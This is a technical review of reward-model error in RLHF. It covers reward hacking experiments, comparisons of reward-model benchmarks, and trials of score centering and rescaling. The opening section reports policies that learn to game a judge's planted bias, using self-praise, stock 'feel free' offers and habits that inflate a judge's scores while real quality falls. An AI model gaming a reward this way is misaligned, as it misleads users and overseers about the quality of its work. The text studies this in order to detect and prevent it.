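In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) chose the reward's error themselves. A 27-billion-parameter language model graded answers against a rubric to produce a clean score. The same model then checked each answer for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and answers with that feature received a 0.5-point bonus. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the sum and tracked the clean score separately.

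The experiments covered four features on two sets of tasks. VerInstruct tests how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench consists of medical questions. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task set, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean score stalled or fell while the total score kept rising. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the policy learned to end its answers with offers beginning "feel free".

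| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

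They define hacking as starting when both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature pass certain thresholds. This marks when the feature became common, which is not necessarily when the clean score started to fall. The start also depends on the thresholds chosen, and other reasonable choices put it as late as step 443 in the format run.

The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was unrelated to success. A ratio of 0.53 would result if, for example, 20 percent of successful answers contained self-praise and 32 percent of the others did. Hacking generally began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that, before the policy has discovered the bonus, training on the clean score encourages a feature that good answers tend to have and discourages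 one they tend to lack.

This creates a problem for audits of the base policy. If two features are equally common, a bonus for the one associated with good answers lowers the correlation between score and gold reward less than a bonus for the other. The first bonus would therefore look like the milder error in an audit, even though the results suggest that the policy would exploit it sooner.

How often the policy produces a feature probably matters too. Hacking did not occur in two combinations, blessing phrases in VerInstruct and a particular format in HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues think this is because such answers were rare. If none of the answers to a prompt has the feature, the bonus adds nothing to the reward variance, so the policy gets no signal to produce it. With only six cases of hacking, it is hard to separate the effect of the odds ratio from that of the feature's frequency.

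The size of the bonus had a smaller effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 point made hacking start earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133 for particular words in HealthBench, and at step 262 instead of step 316 for the format in VerInstruct.

Once hacking had begun, its growth depended more on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it succeeded in at least 95 percent of attempts for three features but in only 66 percent for the format. The format also spread slowest, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers regardless of the bonus size.

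Hacking that started earlier did not necessarily do more damage. Training without a planted bias gave scores of 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. In both cases, the policies that learned self-praise started hacking last but had the lowest final scores, below those of the untrained policy (42.8 and 31.7).

### What a simulated judge cannot show about people

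In all these experiments, the gold reward is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments therefore leave out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between what labelers mark as better and what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a simulated judge were fooled in the same way, the gold reward would rise and the experiment would record an improvement.

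Wang and colleagues also tested their policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where another language model compares answers. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct was much worse at following instructions than the policy trained without a planted bias, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. They suspect that the habits it had learned appealed to the Arena-Hard judge.

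They also compared their clean scores with human scores from two of the authors, using answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps. The average absolute difference was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows rough agreement on a small sample, but an average difference doesn't separate ranking errors from errors in scale or offset. It also doesn't show whether the judge was biased toward the kind of answer that training made more common.

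Simulated labels also contain simpler mistakes than human ones. Gao and colleagues used labels without noise. In the noisy version of the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, random errors reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, but each error was independent and more likely when two answers were close in quality. More data averages out such errors. But if most labelers prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, a larger dataset will teach the reward model that preference more accurately. The square-root-log formula would then describe progress toward the labelers' choices, which may differ from what they would want on reflection.

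Some of the numbers also depend on the choice of gold model. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the policy improved slowly when trained on the gold reward, partly because only 26 percent of that reward's variance was between answers to the same prompt. The share was 35 percent for the other gold model they tried, with a smaller policy, and nobody has measured it for human ratings of the same answers.

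Gao and colleagues believe the policies in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warn that their formulas may not hold for a policy that can.

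## Comparisons across many reward models

Before paying for a training run, developers choosing among existing reward models need a measurement that predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Researchers have looked for such a measurement in four studies. In each, they measured between 9 and 14 reward models in several ways, used every model to train a policy or select answers, and checked which measurement best matched the outcome.

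### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine popular reward models that had high RewardBench scores, then had members of the public judge the results. The base policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the preferred one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

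Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine policies and a few untrained models. The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the base policy scored 1178. On the site's Elo scale, a 44-point gap means users prefer the higher-scoring policy about 56 percent of the time.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 12 metrics. Seven use 16,038 earlier human votes on answers from 20 language models, and five use problems whose answers a program can check. Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the Arena scores. The benchmark's overall correlation with those scores was 0.77. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, perhaps because any weakness can be exploited during training.

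Spearman and Kendall correlations also measure ordering, but they predicted almost nothing because they were used to compare rankings of language models, not of answers. Frick and colleagues used each reward model's scores to rank the 20 language models and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Each language model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, so random mistakes mostly cancel out. Suppose one language model writes the better answer in 60 percent of its comparisons with another, and a reward model orders only 57 percent of pairs correctly. If its mistakes are random, it still favors the better language model 51.4 percent of the time, and with enough comparisons, it will rank the two correctly. During training, however, all the answers come from one policy, so the ability to rank language models doesn't help.

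The figures for hard prompts in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post by the same team, show how much the two measures can differ.

| Reward model | Answer pairs ordered correctly | Spearman correlation over 20 language models | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
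| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |

The Skywork model was the best of the nine at ranking language models and the worst at ranking answers. In the figures for hard prompts, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with Arena score across all nine, and the Spearman measure has a correlation of −0.05.

This experiment could only test discrimination. DPO receives pairs of answers without scores, and only the order of the scores determines the pairs. Doubling a reward model's scores, or adding a different constant for each prompt, would have produced the same training data. All the answers also came from the base policy, so no reward model had to score the unfamiliar answers a policy may drift toward.

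Some of the other metrics measure how reward models perform under stronger optimization, by tracking how often a model picks a correct answer as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number grew. These metrics predicted the Arena results less well than accuracy on human votes did, but Frick and colleagues think they may be useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

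### Ranking several answers to one prompt

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that Spearman and Kendall correlations predict the results of optimization much better when they compare answers to the same prompt, though the models it tested are weak by today's standards. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with 8 billion parameters, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured the gain in gold reward from optimizing against the imperfect model, divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold model. They optimized using best-of-n with 1,280 answers, and using PPO without a KL penalty.

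The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench pairs and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different outcomes. Wen and colleagues then sampled five new answers per prompt and compared several measurements.

| Measurement | Correlation with best-of-n outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
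| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The measures of discrimination were nearly interchangeable here. Calibration error, the only measure that depends on the size of score gaps, barely predicted the outcome.

That result doesn't show that scale is unimportant in general. Scale has no effect on best-of-n and only a limited effect on PPO without a KL penalty, so a fair test would need a fixed KL penalty. Calibration error also partly reflects ranking ability.

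Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if each score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solved the equations numerically, but Sheppard's formula gives an exact answer:

rise in gold reward / rise in score = cos²(π × accuracy)

The ratio is 0.10 at an accuracy of 60 percent, 0.35 at 70 percent and 0.65 at 80 percent. Wen and colleagues call this ratio the degree of overoptimization, but in this normal case the shortfall is only a scale error.

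Their results did not follow this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as optimization increased, but with another it fell for nearly every reward model, even at similar accuracy. Accuracy therefore did not predict whether the gold reward would fall.

The choice of test answers also affected the predictions. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred answers ranked near the top and the rejected ones in the middle, which fits the theory that errors among the best answers matter most. For best-of-n, pairs from the middle and bottom of the ranking worked better. Wen and colleagues attribute this to gentler optimization, which seems odd because picking one answer from 1,280 is strong optimization.

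### Benchmarks that reward the wrong skill

Accuracy can also fail because the test pairs are too easy to tell apart. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct final answer serves as the gold reward. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and an early version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 after GPT-4o rewrote them step by step.

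| Reward model | Accuracy on original pairs | After GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions | With wrong solutions from many models as well | Problems solved with best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 87.8% | 67.5% | 37.8% |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.9% | 52.8% |

The OpenAssistant model scored 95 percent on the original pairs but no better than chance on the most varied pairs, so its high score probably reflected length or style. The Qwen model had a mediocre score on the original pairs but picked far better solutions.

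Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building a test by how well each predicted a quantity they call the degree of overoptimization, γ. They plot the gold reward of the answers that best-of-n selects against √KL, once with the reward model choosing and once with the gold standard choosing, and fit a curve to each. Then

γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold standard's curve

If scores and gold rewards are jointly normal, the reward model achieves a fraction r of the possible gain at every n, so γ = 1 − r. Despite its name, γ then measures ranking ability. For example, a reward model that picks at random has a γ of 1, even though the gold reward stays constant as n increases.

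For one of the two policies, RewardBench's original pairs explained only 3 percent of the variance in γ across the 14 reward models. Pairing a rewritten solution with one wrong solution from a random language model raised this to 82 percent. A test with three correct and three wrong solutions from various models explained 94 percent when a reward model had to score every correct solution above every wrong one to pass. Rewording a single solution in different styles helped much less than collecting solutions from different models.

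γ was also closely related to the final results, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. For best-of-n, the relation is almost circular, because Kim and colleagues computed γ from best-of-n on the same problems. PPO is a better test, though they could run it with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. For the first policy, the published figures give an r² of 0.75. The ten trained policies solved between 26.0 and 30.2 percent of 500 problems, and each of these percentages has a standard error of about 2 points.

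The tests that best predicted γ did not best predict PPO results. One test had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another test's r² for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks purely to match γ. But with ten reward models, the difference in r² for PPO could easily be due to chance.

### Errors that help training

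All these measurements treat every wrong score as a defect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors do no harm and others speed up training. They study a simplified policy that gives each answer a number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If the answers share no features, exact policy gradient training changes each logit at the speed

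speed = probability of the answer × its advantage

Here the baseline for the advantage is the policy's average score. A likely answer with a modest advantage can therefore gain probability much faster than a rare answer with a larger advantage.

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1 percent of the time, a middling answer 20 percent of the time, and each of 79 bad answers 1 percent of the time. The gold reward is 1 for the excellent answer, 0.8 for the middling answer and −1 for each bad answer, the values that Shang and colleagues used in a simulation. The table compares training on the gold reward with training on a faulty reward model that scores the middling answer −1 instead of 0.8.

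| Answer | Gold reward | Speed under the gold reward | Faulty score | Speed under the faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | +0.016 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Middling | 0.8 | +0.284 | −1 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | −1 | −0.004 | −1 | −0.0002 |

Under the gold reward, the middling answer's logit grows 17 times as fast as the excellent answer's, so the excellent answer's probability falls at first, along with that of every other answer except the middling one. Once the policy gives the middling answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The excellent answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a tiny probability, so training nearly stops. Under the faulty score, only the excellent answer has a positive advantage, and the policy shifts directly toward it.

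In the simulation, the policy trained on the gold reward stalled in this way, and the delay was longer when the excellent answer was rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The result depends on how the answers are related. If the middling and excellent answers share features, learning one may help the policy learn the other. If their features conflict, the policy may never reach the excellent answer.

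This mechanism leads to a classification of errors.

- A wrong score is usually benign if it lies below the policy's average score, since training doesn't make such an answer more likely. The exception is an answer that is in fact the best one.
- A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives is also benign, at least over a limited period of training.
- A low score for a middling answer can be beneficial if the policy gives that answer more often than the best one.
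- A high score for a bad answer is harmful. If it exceeds the best answer's score, the policy may learn the bad answer for good. A middling score can still do harm by trapping the policy for a long time.

### What beneficial errors mean for the split

The faulty reward model in the example does very poorly under Murphy's identity. Its correlation with the gold reward is 0.22, and its mean squared error is 0.65, of which 0.52 is discrimination error, 0.13 is offset and almost none is scale error. Giving every answer the average gold reward would produce an error of only 0.54. Yet the policy reaches the excellent answer sooner with this reward model than with the gold reward.

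None of the identity's three terms can be negative, so no error can count in a reward model's favor. How fast a policy learns from the score also depends on which answers the policy gives and how often. A split of the squared error cannot reflect this unless it treats different answers differently.

The same error does harm when the score is used to select answers directly. Choosing the best of 4 answers from this policy by gold reward gives an average gold reward of 0.11. Choosing by the faulty reward model gives −0.57, little better than −0.62 for a random answer, because its scores do not separate the middling answer from the bad ones. The theorem concerns the speed of training. Given enough time, training on the gold reward also reaches the excellent answer, and the ideal KL-penalized policy for the gold reward is by definition the best one. Squared error therefore remains a sensible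 measure for selecting or reporting answers, but a low error does not guarantee fast training.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classification to create a new metric, harm-aware accuracy. Under this metric, a wrong ranking isn't a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt. Suppose that average is 2. If the preferred answer scores 0.5 and the rejected answer scores 1, the ranking is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If they score 2.5 and 3, it is a mistake under both.

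Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes the average in the same way, so the metric ignores offset and scale. It measures discrimination in a way that depends on the policy. One weakness is that a few extremely high scores raise the average, so the metric counts fewer of the mistakes among the other answers.

To test the metric, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, and repeated each run three times. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

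Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The results were similar with a different gold model, with other prompts, and when a GPT model judged the trained policies. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much weaker predictor of the gains than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suspect that no metric based on rankings can predict training reliably, because rankings contain too little information about the gold reward.

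They also tested the trap with rewards that a program can check. A language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only if the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy could end up learning only the easy one from half points, but could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. Half points tended to work well when the constraints were about equally easy. They can also be necessary at the start if the policy almost never satisfies both constraints, because an all-or-nothing reward then gives it almost nothing to learn from.

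### Which components the studies tested

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Measures of discrimination and their correlation with the outcome | Measures of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Accuracy and related metrics, 0.77 overall; rankings of language models, near 0 | None for answers |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n, PPO | Accuracy, 0.75 and 0.61; within-prompt correlations, about 0.66 to 0.69 | Calibration error, 0.17 and 0.06 |
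| Kim and colleagues | 14 (10 and 9 for PPO) | Best-of-n, PPO | Best test design, about 0.91 for PPO | None |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Accuracy and harm-aware accuracy, below 0.4 and sometimes negative | None |

None of the four studies measured offset (overall or for each prompt), compared the spread of the scores with the ideal spread, or checked whether the scale differs between prompts. Frick and colleagues included a Brier score, which penalizes overconfidence, but they applied it to predictions about which language model ranks higher. On hard prompts, the Brier score had almost no correlation with Arena scores. Razin and colleagues linked reward variance to the speed of early training, but reward variance measures only the spread, not how far it is from the ideal.

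Leaving out offset is reasonable because it cancels in all of these optimization methods. But the studies don't show how much scale matters in PPO and RLOO with a KL penalty.

### Limits of the correlations

With so few reward models, the correlations are very imprecise. Across nine reward models, the usual 95 percent interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95 for an observed correlation of 0.77, and from −0.66 to 0.66 for an observed correlation of zero. Frick and colleagues also computed more than 70 correlations from the same nine policies, so the highest ones are probably partly due to luck. With 13 reward models, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.4 runs from −0.19 to 0.78. Reliably detecting a true correlation of that size would take about 47 reward models.

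Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations all come from ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent ones would. When the researchers varied the KL penalty with the same reward models, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results was 0.48 without a penalty, compared with 0.61 in their main experiment.

The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. Kim and colleagues included some close to random and some excellent, which makes a strong correlation easier to find. Frick and colleagues took only top scorers on RewardBench, and found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. If the relation between a metric and the outcome is linear with constant scatter, halving the spread of the metric lowers a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.55. A metric that separates good reward models from bad ones may therefore be little help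 in choosing among good ones.

Components can also vary together, and then a correlation cannot show which one caused the outcome. Reversing training labels, as Wen and colleagues did, makes a reward model rank worse and also narrows the spread of its scores. If labelers always agreed on a pair of responses and 15 percent of such labels were then reversed, the loss would be lowest when the two scores were 1.7 points apart. With 30 percent reversed, it would be lowest at 0.8 points. Accuracy and spread would fall together, and an effect of spread could be mistaken for an effect of accuracy. Separating them requires changing the scale of one reward model without changing its ranking.

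The correlations also depend on the training method and the policy. In Wen and colleagues' study, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-n outcome on those prompts but at only 0.15 with the PPO outcome. The overall correlation for PPO was 0.48 without a KL penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. The same 13 reward models gave different correlations for each of the four language models that Shang and colleagues trained, so a metric that works for one policy needs to be retested on another.

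## Trials of rescaling, centering and better ranking

Unlike a correlation across reward models, a trial can isolate one component of the error if it changes only that component and keeps the rest of training the same. Researchers have tried fixes for offset, scale and ranking ability, but many of these fixes change more than one component, and some trials did not train a policy with the reward model.

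### Penalties that center the scores

Xu and colleagues control the level of the scores with a penalty on the average score of each training pair:

penalty = 0.01 × ((r(preferred) + r(rejected)) / 2)²

Scores of 101 and 100 add 101 to the loss, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 add nothing, even though both pairs differ by 1.

Learning from unlabeled answers required comparable score levels. The reward model learns each user's preferences from 25 to 150 comparisons, labels further answers one at a time as good or bad for that user, and then trains on its own labels. The table gives within-prompt ranking accuracy on two datasets.

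| Training | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| With centering | 70.9% | 69.1% |
| With self-labeled answers | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| With both | 71.6% | 70.9% |

For users whose comparisons were in the training data, centering alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in each of four settings. Self-labeling lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centering and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centering.

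In a separate check without self-labeling, the penalty changed within-prompt accuracy by −0.02 ± 0.14 points on HelpSteer2 and 0.00 ± 0.36 points on Reddit. It did improve comparisons between prompts. Xu and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss for a preferred answer to one prompt against a rejected answer to another, and the penalty lowered this loss in all 70 runs, at every weight tested. They also prove that this cross-prompt loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair averages, which is the variance the penalty shrinks. At a weight of 1, a hundred times their usual setting, the penalty made the ordinary loss worse.

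These reward models were small linear layers on top of a fixed network, so centering could change the ranking less than it could with full training. The cross-prompt test also counts an answer as good if it won its own pair, however poor it was. Centering pulls every pair toward 0, which suits that test but removes real differences between prompts as well as mistaken ones. In the example where the sky answers have gold rewards of 0 to 3 and the tides answers 4 to 7, perfect centering would give the best sky answer the same score as the best tides answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's average made selection across prompts worse.

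Xu and colleagues did not train a policy, and in ordinary RLHF the offset would have canceled out. Other evidence on centering is thin. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tried weights from 0 to 0.1 for a similar penalty and left it out of the final recipe. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used a similar penalty in a reward model for mathematics that picked the correct solution in 81 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4.1. They did not train the same model without the penalty, so the effect of centering is unknown.

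### When an offset does reach the policy

An offset can change the policy's updates if the training data come from an older version of the policy. This is common in large training systems, which keep generating answers while the policy updates. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regularized Score Centering* that a constant c in the reward multiplies the average gradient of the answers' log probabilities. That average is zero over the current policy's own answers, so the offset cancels out, but it is not zero over an older policy's answers.

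If the policy now gives answer A 80 percent of the time, and the version that produced the data gave it 50 percent of the time, the constant offset c pushes A's logit by c × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.3c. The offset therefore moves the policy back toward the older version if c is positive and further away if c is negative.

Subtracting the average score of each group of answers, as GRPO does, removes a reward model's offset. A version of the problem remains within each answer, where the expected final reward changes from word to word. Bai and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average gradient. Most of their improvement comes from adding a KL penalty toward the older policy, so it isn't evidence that offsets do much damage in practice.

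### Keeping the batch average at zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalize the squared average of all scores in a training batch. This looks like a pure offset fix. For batches of B randomly drawn pairs, the penalty is on average

(overall average score)² + (variance of the pair averages) / B

The penalty by Xu and colleagues has the same two parts but no division by B. With 64 pairs in a batch, the batch version therefore penalizes differences between pairs 1/64 as strongly.

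Hong and colleagues wanted to prevent extreme scores. A reward model computes a vector for each answer, called a hidden state. The score is the length of this vector times the length of the output layer's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the two. In their runs the weight vector's length stayed at about 1, so training widened the gaps between scores mainly by changing the hidden states, whose lengths became increasingly uneven. They argue that this unevenness makes reward models fail on unfamiliar text, and they found less unevenness with the penalty.

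They trained reward models with and without the penalty on 51,200 pairs, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The penalty improved accuracy on new answers to familiar prompts, on new prompts, on answers from new language models, and on new prompts and new models together. In a larger trial with 8-billion-parameter reward models, it raised accuracy on complex tasks by more than 5 percent. A policy trained with RLOO against the reward model with the penalty wrote answers 40 percent shorter. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, rose by 7 percent.

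The change in average score cannot have caused these gains, since neither ranking accuracy nor RLOO depends on it. Better ranking is the more likely cause, but the penalty on extreme scores probably also changed the spread of scores. Training a third policy on the ordinary reward model's scores, multiplied by a constant to match the new spread, would separate the two effects.

### Changing the gaps between rewards

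Scale is easier to study when a program computes the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write programs that are both correct and fast. The reward for a correct program rose as its average running time fell, either in proportion to the time or on a logarithmic scale. The last column of the table shows how many programs were correct and as fast as the top 30 percent of human solutions.

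| Tests | Reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correctness only | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Original | Runtime, linear | 44.9% | 8.3% |
| Original | Runtime, logarithmic | 43.2% | 8.3% |
| Improved | Correctness only | 46.9% | 9.3% |
| Improved | Runtime, linear | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Improved | Runtime, logarithmic | 42.5% | 11.1% |

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic speed reward hardly affected the share of fast programs, but the choice of tests mattered more. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small timing errors could put two programs in the wrong order. The improved set included longer tests that separated fast programs from slow ones. Rewarding speed raised the share of fast programs by 0.6 points with the original tests and by 1.6 to 1.8 points with the improved ones, although the share of correct programs fell.

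Timing measurements also had offset and scale errors. The servers ran faster at some times than at others, so Chambon and colleagues corrected stored times with a multiplier and a shift. This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. Using the same multiplier and shift for all the data would have kept the order and left that correlation unchanged. The correction therefore removed offset and scale errors that differed between groups of measurements and had caused ranking errors in the pooled data, as between-prompt offsets do.

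A later experiment ranked each program against human solutions and changed how much of the reward depended on speed. Wrong programs always received −1.

| Reward for a correct program | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, depending on speed | 47.6% | 12.7% |
| 0.33 to 1 | 47.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.4% | 10.4% |
| Full reward if in the fastest 30 percent, otherwise the same as a wrong program | 46.2% | 19.1% |

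None of these rewards ranks a slower program above a faster one, yet the results differ greatly. Moving from the first row to the third halves the gaps among correct programs and widens the gap between the slowest correct program and a wrong one. Changing β cannot undo this, because it would scale all of these gaps by the same factor.

The pass-or-fail reward in the last row discards most of the ranking, but it produced the most fast programs. Chambon and colleagues suspect that coarse reward levels filter out timing noise. The reward also uses the same cutoff as the table, but this does not fully explain its lead. It still beat the first row's reward, by 6.0 percent to 4.2 percent, on a stricter test that required a place in the fastest 10 percent.

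### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's original form rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. The effect is easiest to see by comparing the blue sky answers with a second prompt's answers, which barely differ from one another.

| | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky prompt | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.12 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Second prompt | 1.53, 1.51, 1.49, 1.47 | 0.022 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

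The advantages are identical, so both prompts influence the policy equally. If the reward model's scores are typically off by 0.05 points, the order of the answers to the second prompt is mostly due to chance, and training gives that order as much weight as the real differences between the answers about the sky.

Whether the division helps depends on why the scores are close together. It would restore the artificially shrunk scores in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. In the next example, the scores are close together because the answers are similar. Each score equals the gold reward plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

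| | Answers that differ | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of gold rewards | 1 | 0.1 |
| Spread of scores | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Ideal spread | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Spread after division | 1 | 1 |

The ideal spread is 46 times as large for the first prompt as for the second. The spread of the raw scores is only 2.2 times as large, and the division reduces this ratio to 1. Skipping the division would be better here, though still far from ideal.

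A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Chambon and colleagues adopted it, citing its developers' argument that the division favors prompts of certain difficulty. With pass-or-fail rewards, if four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, it is 0.33, and the division triples them. Prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always passes therefore gain influence.

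The problem is worse when timing is noisy, because one random fluctuation can create the only difference in a group. Chambon and colleagues made this change together with four others to their training recipe, so their main results don't isolate its effect. The argument against the division is sound, but these trials don't measure how much the division matters.

### Curved transformations

Some developers pass scores through a curve before training. In 2024 Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed the log-sigmoid, and in 2025 Jiayi Fu and colleagues proposed a sigmoid. The log-sigmoid version is

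new score = log sigmoid(r − reference)

Since sigmoid(r − reference) is the Bradley–Terry probability of beating an answer with the reference score, the new score is the logarithm of that probability. It rises with r, so the answers keep their order, but gaps between high scores shrink more than gaps between low ones. With a reference of 2, the sky scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become −0.31, −0.69, −1.31 and −2.13. The gaps, originally all 1, become 0.38, 0.62 and 0.81.

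No choice of β can reproduce the effect of curving the scores. If the base policy gives two answers equally often, the ideal policy gives the better one exp(gap/β) times as often as the other. With the original scores, this factor is the same for every neighboring pair at any given β, but with the curved scores it is 1.46 for A and B, 1.86 for B and C, and 2.26 for C and D. In the last row of the table, β is set so that A appears as often as it does with the curved scores.

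| Scores | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 45% | 31% | 17% | 7% |
| Original | 2.04 | 45% | 28% | 17% | 10% |

For the same share of A, the curve gives the false answer D less often and the flattering answer B more often. It puts more of the pressure on avoiding bad answers and less on improving good ones. It also compresses extreme scores, so scores of 5 and 50 end up only 0.05 apart. This kind of flattening protects against the rare enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues describe.

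Applying a curve to the scores can make offsets matter again. If the reference is 2 for every prompt and an offset raises all the sky scores by 2 points, they move to the flatter part of the curve, and A's share falls from 45 to 31 percent. Using the score of a reference answer to the same prompt prevents this, because the offset raises both scores equally.

Di and colleagues tested a flattened reward while training a model to write wrong but convincing solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model scored how convincing the solutions were, and one version of the reward limited these scores to between −3.5 and 3.5 and rounded them to 11 levels. The researchers then used the solutions as the rejected answers in DPO for another model.

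| Training | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 33.3 |
| Without the reward model's score | 32.3 |
| With raw scores | 32.3 |
| With limited and rounded scores | 34.5 |

Raw scores were no better than leaving the reward model out, while flattened scores gave a 2.2-point improvement. Di and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting small differences in the raw scores late in training. The result fits with the success of coarse rewards for fast programs, but the evidence is indirect because the reward was used to train the model that wrote the wrong solutions, not the model that was tested.

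### A judge with better ranking and calibration

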